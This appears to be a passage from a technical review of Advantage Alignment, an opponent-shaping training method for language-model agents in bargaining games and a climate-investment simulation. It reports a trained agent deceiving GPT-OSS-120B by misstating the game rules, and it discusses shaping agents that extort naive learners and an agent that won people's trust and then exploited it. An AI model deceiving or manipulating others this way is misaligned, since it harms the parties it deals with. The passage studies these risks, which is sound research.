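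The training method was a multi-agent version of GRPO, a policy-gradient method for language models that does without a critic. Piche and colleagues started K games from the same random seed and compared each game's return from round t onwards with the average of the others:

$$A^{i,(k)}_t=G^{i,(k)}_t-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\ne k}G^{i,(m)}_t ,$$

where G is player i's discounted return and k and m label the games. They computed both players' advantages this way and put them into the two-player Advantage Alignment formula. Each agent was a small set of extra weights attached to a shared model, which made it cheap to keep a buffer of earlier versions. Half of the training games were against opponents from this buffer.

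Replacing the critic in this way makes each advantage contain the whole return from its round onwards, so the agent's "past" advantages also include its present and later rewards. In the last of 10 rounds at γ = 0.9, the agent's present reward has a weight of 3.6 in the sum of past advantages, compared with 4.0 for its reward from the round before. The shaping term therefore depends on the agent's present gains as well as on how the opponent has treated it. The experiments don't show how much this matters.

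Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary GRPO, in which each agent maximises only its own reward. All of them became greedy in all three games, even those that had cooperated more at the start. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but then asked for every coin.

They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment in eight runs per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other. Against an opponent that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected. The table gives average payoffs per round in the other two games. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy agents followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they were models trained with GRPO, the cooperators on the sum of both players' rewards and the greedy agents on their own reward.

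| First player and second player | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

A greedy player gains a lot from an unconditional cooperator. But against an Advantage Alignment agent, it earns only slightly more than it would against another greedy player, and less than it would by cooperating.

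In both bargaining games, these averages include two runs out of eight that ended in greedy play. If those two runs earned exactly what greedy agents earn against themselves, the other six averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, much closer to full cooperation. The greedy runs may also explain why Advantage Alignment agents seem to exploit cooperators in Trust-and-Split. If the greedy runs treated cooperators as the greedy agents did, the other six earned about 43 against cooperators, who earned about 44. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation gives 131 for the Advantage Alignment agents and 114 for the cooperators, so some exploitation there probably comes from the successful runs.

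Advantage Alignment took about 6, 12 and 48 hours per run in the three games on one Nvidia H100 GPU, the same as ordinary GRPO. Without the shaping term, play became greedy in Trust-and-Split, as it had in the prisoner's dilemma, and the average payoff fell to 29.0 in three runs. Removing the buffer had little effect in Trust-and-Split but led to greedy play in Split No-Comm. Telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the bargaining games.

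Training was less reliable on other models. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, all three runs broke down into malformed text. Training can also go wrong if the weight β is too large. Because two negative advantages have a positive product, an agent can increase the product by making its own advantage negative, and so learn to do badly as long as its opponent does badly too.

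### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

A fixed greedy player is a weak test of robustness because a better opponent might find weaknesses that it misses. Piche and colleagues therefore froze their Advantage Alignment agents and trained a new Qwen model against them with ordinary GRPO. Over eight runs in Trust-and-Split, the new model learned to cooperate with the agents rather than exploit them. The Coin Game league could not test whether an opponent could learn to exploit the agents, because its policies were fixed.

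The same training did find weaknesses in models that had not been trained with Advantage Alignment. Against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, the new agent began to gain an advantage after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result after about 150 steps.

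Both of these models date from 2025 and ran with low reasoning effort, so the comparison is weak evidence about stronger models that reason for longer. The Advantage Alignment agents also faced only one kind of attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by policy gradient, and another search method or a larger model might find weaknesses that this test missed.

### Investment under climate risk

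*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies the many-player formula to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors (five and three by default) over 100 years. Each year, the investors choose which companies to fund, and each company chooses what share u of its capital to spend on mitigation (measures that slow climate change). Extreme heat, heavy rain and drought can each occur in any year and destroy some of the companies' capital.

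The dilemma comes from two equations. The first gives the probability of one type of event in year t, and the second gives a company's capital K at the end of the year:

$$P_t=\frac{\mu t}{1+\lambda U_t}+P_0,\qquad K_{t+1}=(1-u)(1+g)(1-XL)\,K .$$

Here U is the companies' total mitigation spending so far, λ measures how effective that spending is, and μ sets how fast the risk rises without mitigation. P₀ is the initial risk, K on the right is the company's capital after the investors have moved their money, and g is its normal growth rate. X is the number of events that year, and L is the share of capital lost per event. A company pays for its own mitigation through the factor 1 − u, but the lower risk benefits everyone. If $1 of mitigation saves each of five companies 40 cents, the company that pays loses 60 cents while the group gains $1.

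Whether there is a dilemma depends on λ. If mitigation barely works, nobody should pay for it, and if it works extremely well, each company gains by paying for it even if no other company does. Private and shared interests conflict only in a range between these extremes. The paper proves that this range exists in a simplified version with fixed investments and no earlier mitigation.

In the original calibration, the simulation did not behave like a dilemma. Even when investors cared almost exclusively about companies' environmental scores, final wealth and mitigation hardly changed. The paper therefore tried four multipliers for λ (1, 50, 70 and 100) and chose 70 because it gave the clearest differences between incentives. The original λ had been set so that holding warming to 1.5°C would take $2.3 trillion of mitigation a year. The rescaled simulation is therefore useful for testing learning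 methods but is poor evidence about real climate policy.

In this modified simulation, Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than PPO agents, including PPO agents with added environmental incentives. They also spread capital more evenly among the companies. Both types of agent reached the lowest final climate risk the simulation allows, a 0.48 chance of at least one damaging event in the last year, but PPO agents spent considerably more on mitigation.

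In a climate dilemma, we would expect self-interested companies to spend too little on mitigation. Here the PPO agents without environmental incentives spent too much and at the wrong times, which complicates the paper's account of the result. Advantage Alignment agents invested mainly when climate risk was rising. They therefore seem to have done better largely because they timed their spending better and wasted less, and there is no direct evidence that they learned to reward cooperation or punish free-riding. The study did not test them against companies or investors trained in another way.

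The comparison with PPO was also not fully controlled. All companies trained with Advantage Alignment shared one policy, as did all investors, while the PPO agents had separate policies. The paper reports that sharing policies made PPO worse, so sharing alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

### Many players and a lagging critic

In experiments with increasing numbers of companies and investors, Advantage Alignment agents kept total wealth high with up to 10 agents. PPO agents trained on the sum of all rewards, the obvious method for maximising total wealth, failed to find the best policies once there were more than two of each. According to the paper, this may be because summed rewards make it hard for each agent to tell which results came from its own actions.

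That explanation is incomplete, because the many-player formula also adds up the advantages of all the other agents. The paper therefore offers a second one. A critic learns from past play, so when the agents are improving, it underestimates their returns. Advantages then look positive on average, and so does the sum of past advantages. Write b for the average of that sum. The shaping term then includes a constant push towards helping the others,

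$$\beta\gamma\,b\sum_{j\ne i}A^j_t ,$$

which fades as the critic catches up. For example, suppose the lag raises each past advantage by 0.1. With the published settings, β = 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, b approaches 0.9 late in a long game. The agent then gives the others' advantages a weight of about 0.16, compared with 1 in training on summed rewards.

The bias could help agents avoid greedy play early in training, but it does not explain why Advantage Alignment beats summed rewards, because it would make the two methods more alike. A small or temporary bias may work better than a large permanent one, but the study did not test the two separately.

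The argument also depends on returns rising. When agents drift towards mutual defection, their returns fall, and a lagging critic overestimates them. The average b is then negative, so the same term pushes each agent to withhold help from the others. A slow critic may therefore speed up either the growth of cooperation or its collapse, depending on which is already under way.

### Access to other agents' rewards

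As in the smaller games, the agents in all three studies trained with access to each other's rewards. A company that trains a bargaining agent usually won't know what goals its competitors have given theirs. A wrong guess could reverse the sign of the agent's estimate of its opponent's advantage, so that it rewards bad treatment and punishes good treatment.

### When only one side shapes

The derivation of Advantage Alignment assumes only that the opponent learns and tends to choose actions that are worth more to it, which also describes simpler programs and, roughly, many people. The opponent doesn't have to shape the agent's learning in return. The same mathematics can therefore describe manipulation, in which one party steers what another learns and the other can't respond in kind. The manipulator's advantage may come from putting more weight on shaping or from estimating more accurately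 what the other party values.

Results for other shaping methods support this concern, since MeVa, M-FOS and COALA-PG all learned to extort naive learners. Trained agents can also steer people. In 2020, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained a neural network to imitate how people make choices, trained an agent to influence that network, and then tested the agent on real people. In a game of trust, an agent trained to maximise its own gains won people's trust and then took advantage of it. Another agent, trained with the same technique but to make the outcome fair, led people towards more equal results.

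One reply is that influence need not be harmful. Tit-for-tat also changes what its partner learns, but it does so openly and leaves a cooperative partner better off. For example, the new model that trained against Piche and colleagues' frozen agents earned more by learning to cooperate than it would have if both sides had been greedy. Manipulation can also arise without opponent shaping. The agent that misled GPT-OSS-120B about the rules had trained with ordinary GRPO against a model that wasn't learning.

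This reply doesn't settle the question for Advantage Alignment, because its agents learned to reciprocate by training against copies of themselves. Extortion came from methods that trained agents against naive learners, which none of these three studies did with Advantage Alignment.

The formula also offers little protection to partners who never retaliate. A partner that always cooperates never does better than expected, so the formula gives it no credit for cooperating, and the ordinary policy gradient favours exploiting it. To test for one-sided manipulation, researchers could train an Advantage Alignment agent only against naive learners and compare what the learners earn with what they would have earned without that agent.
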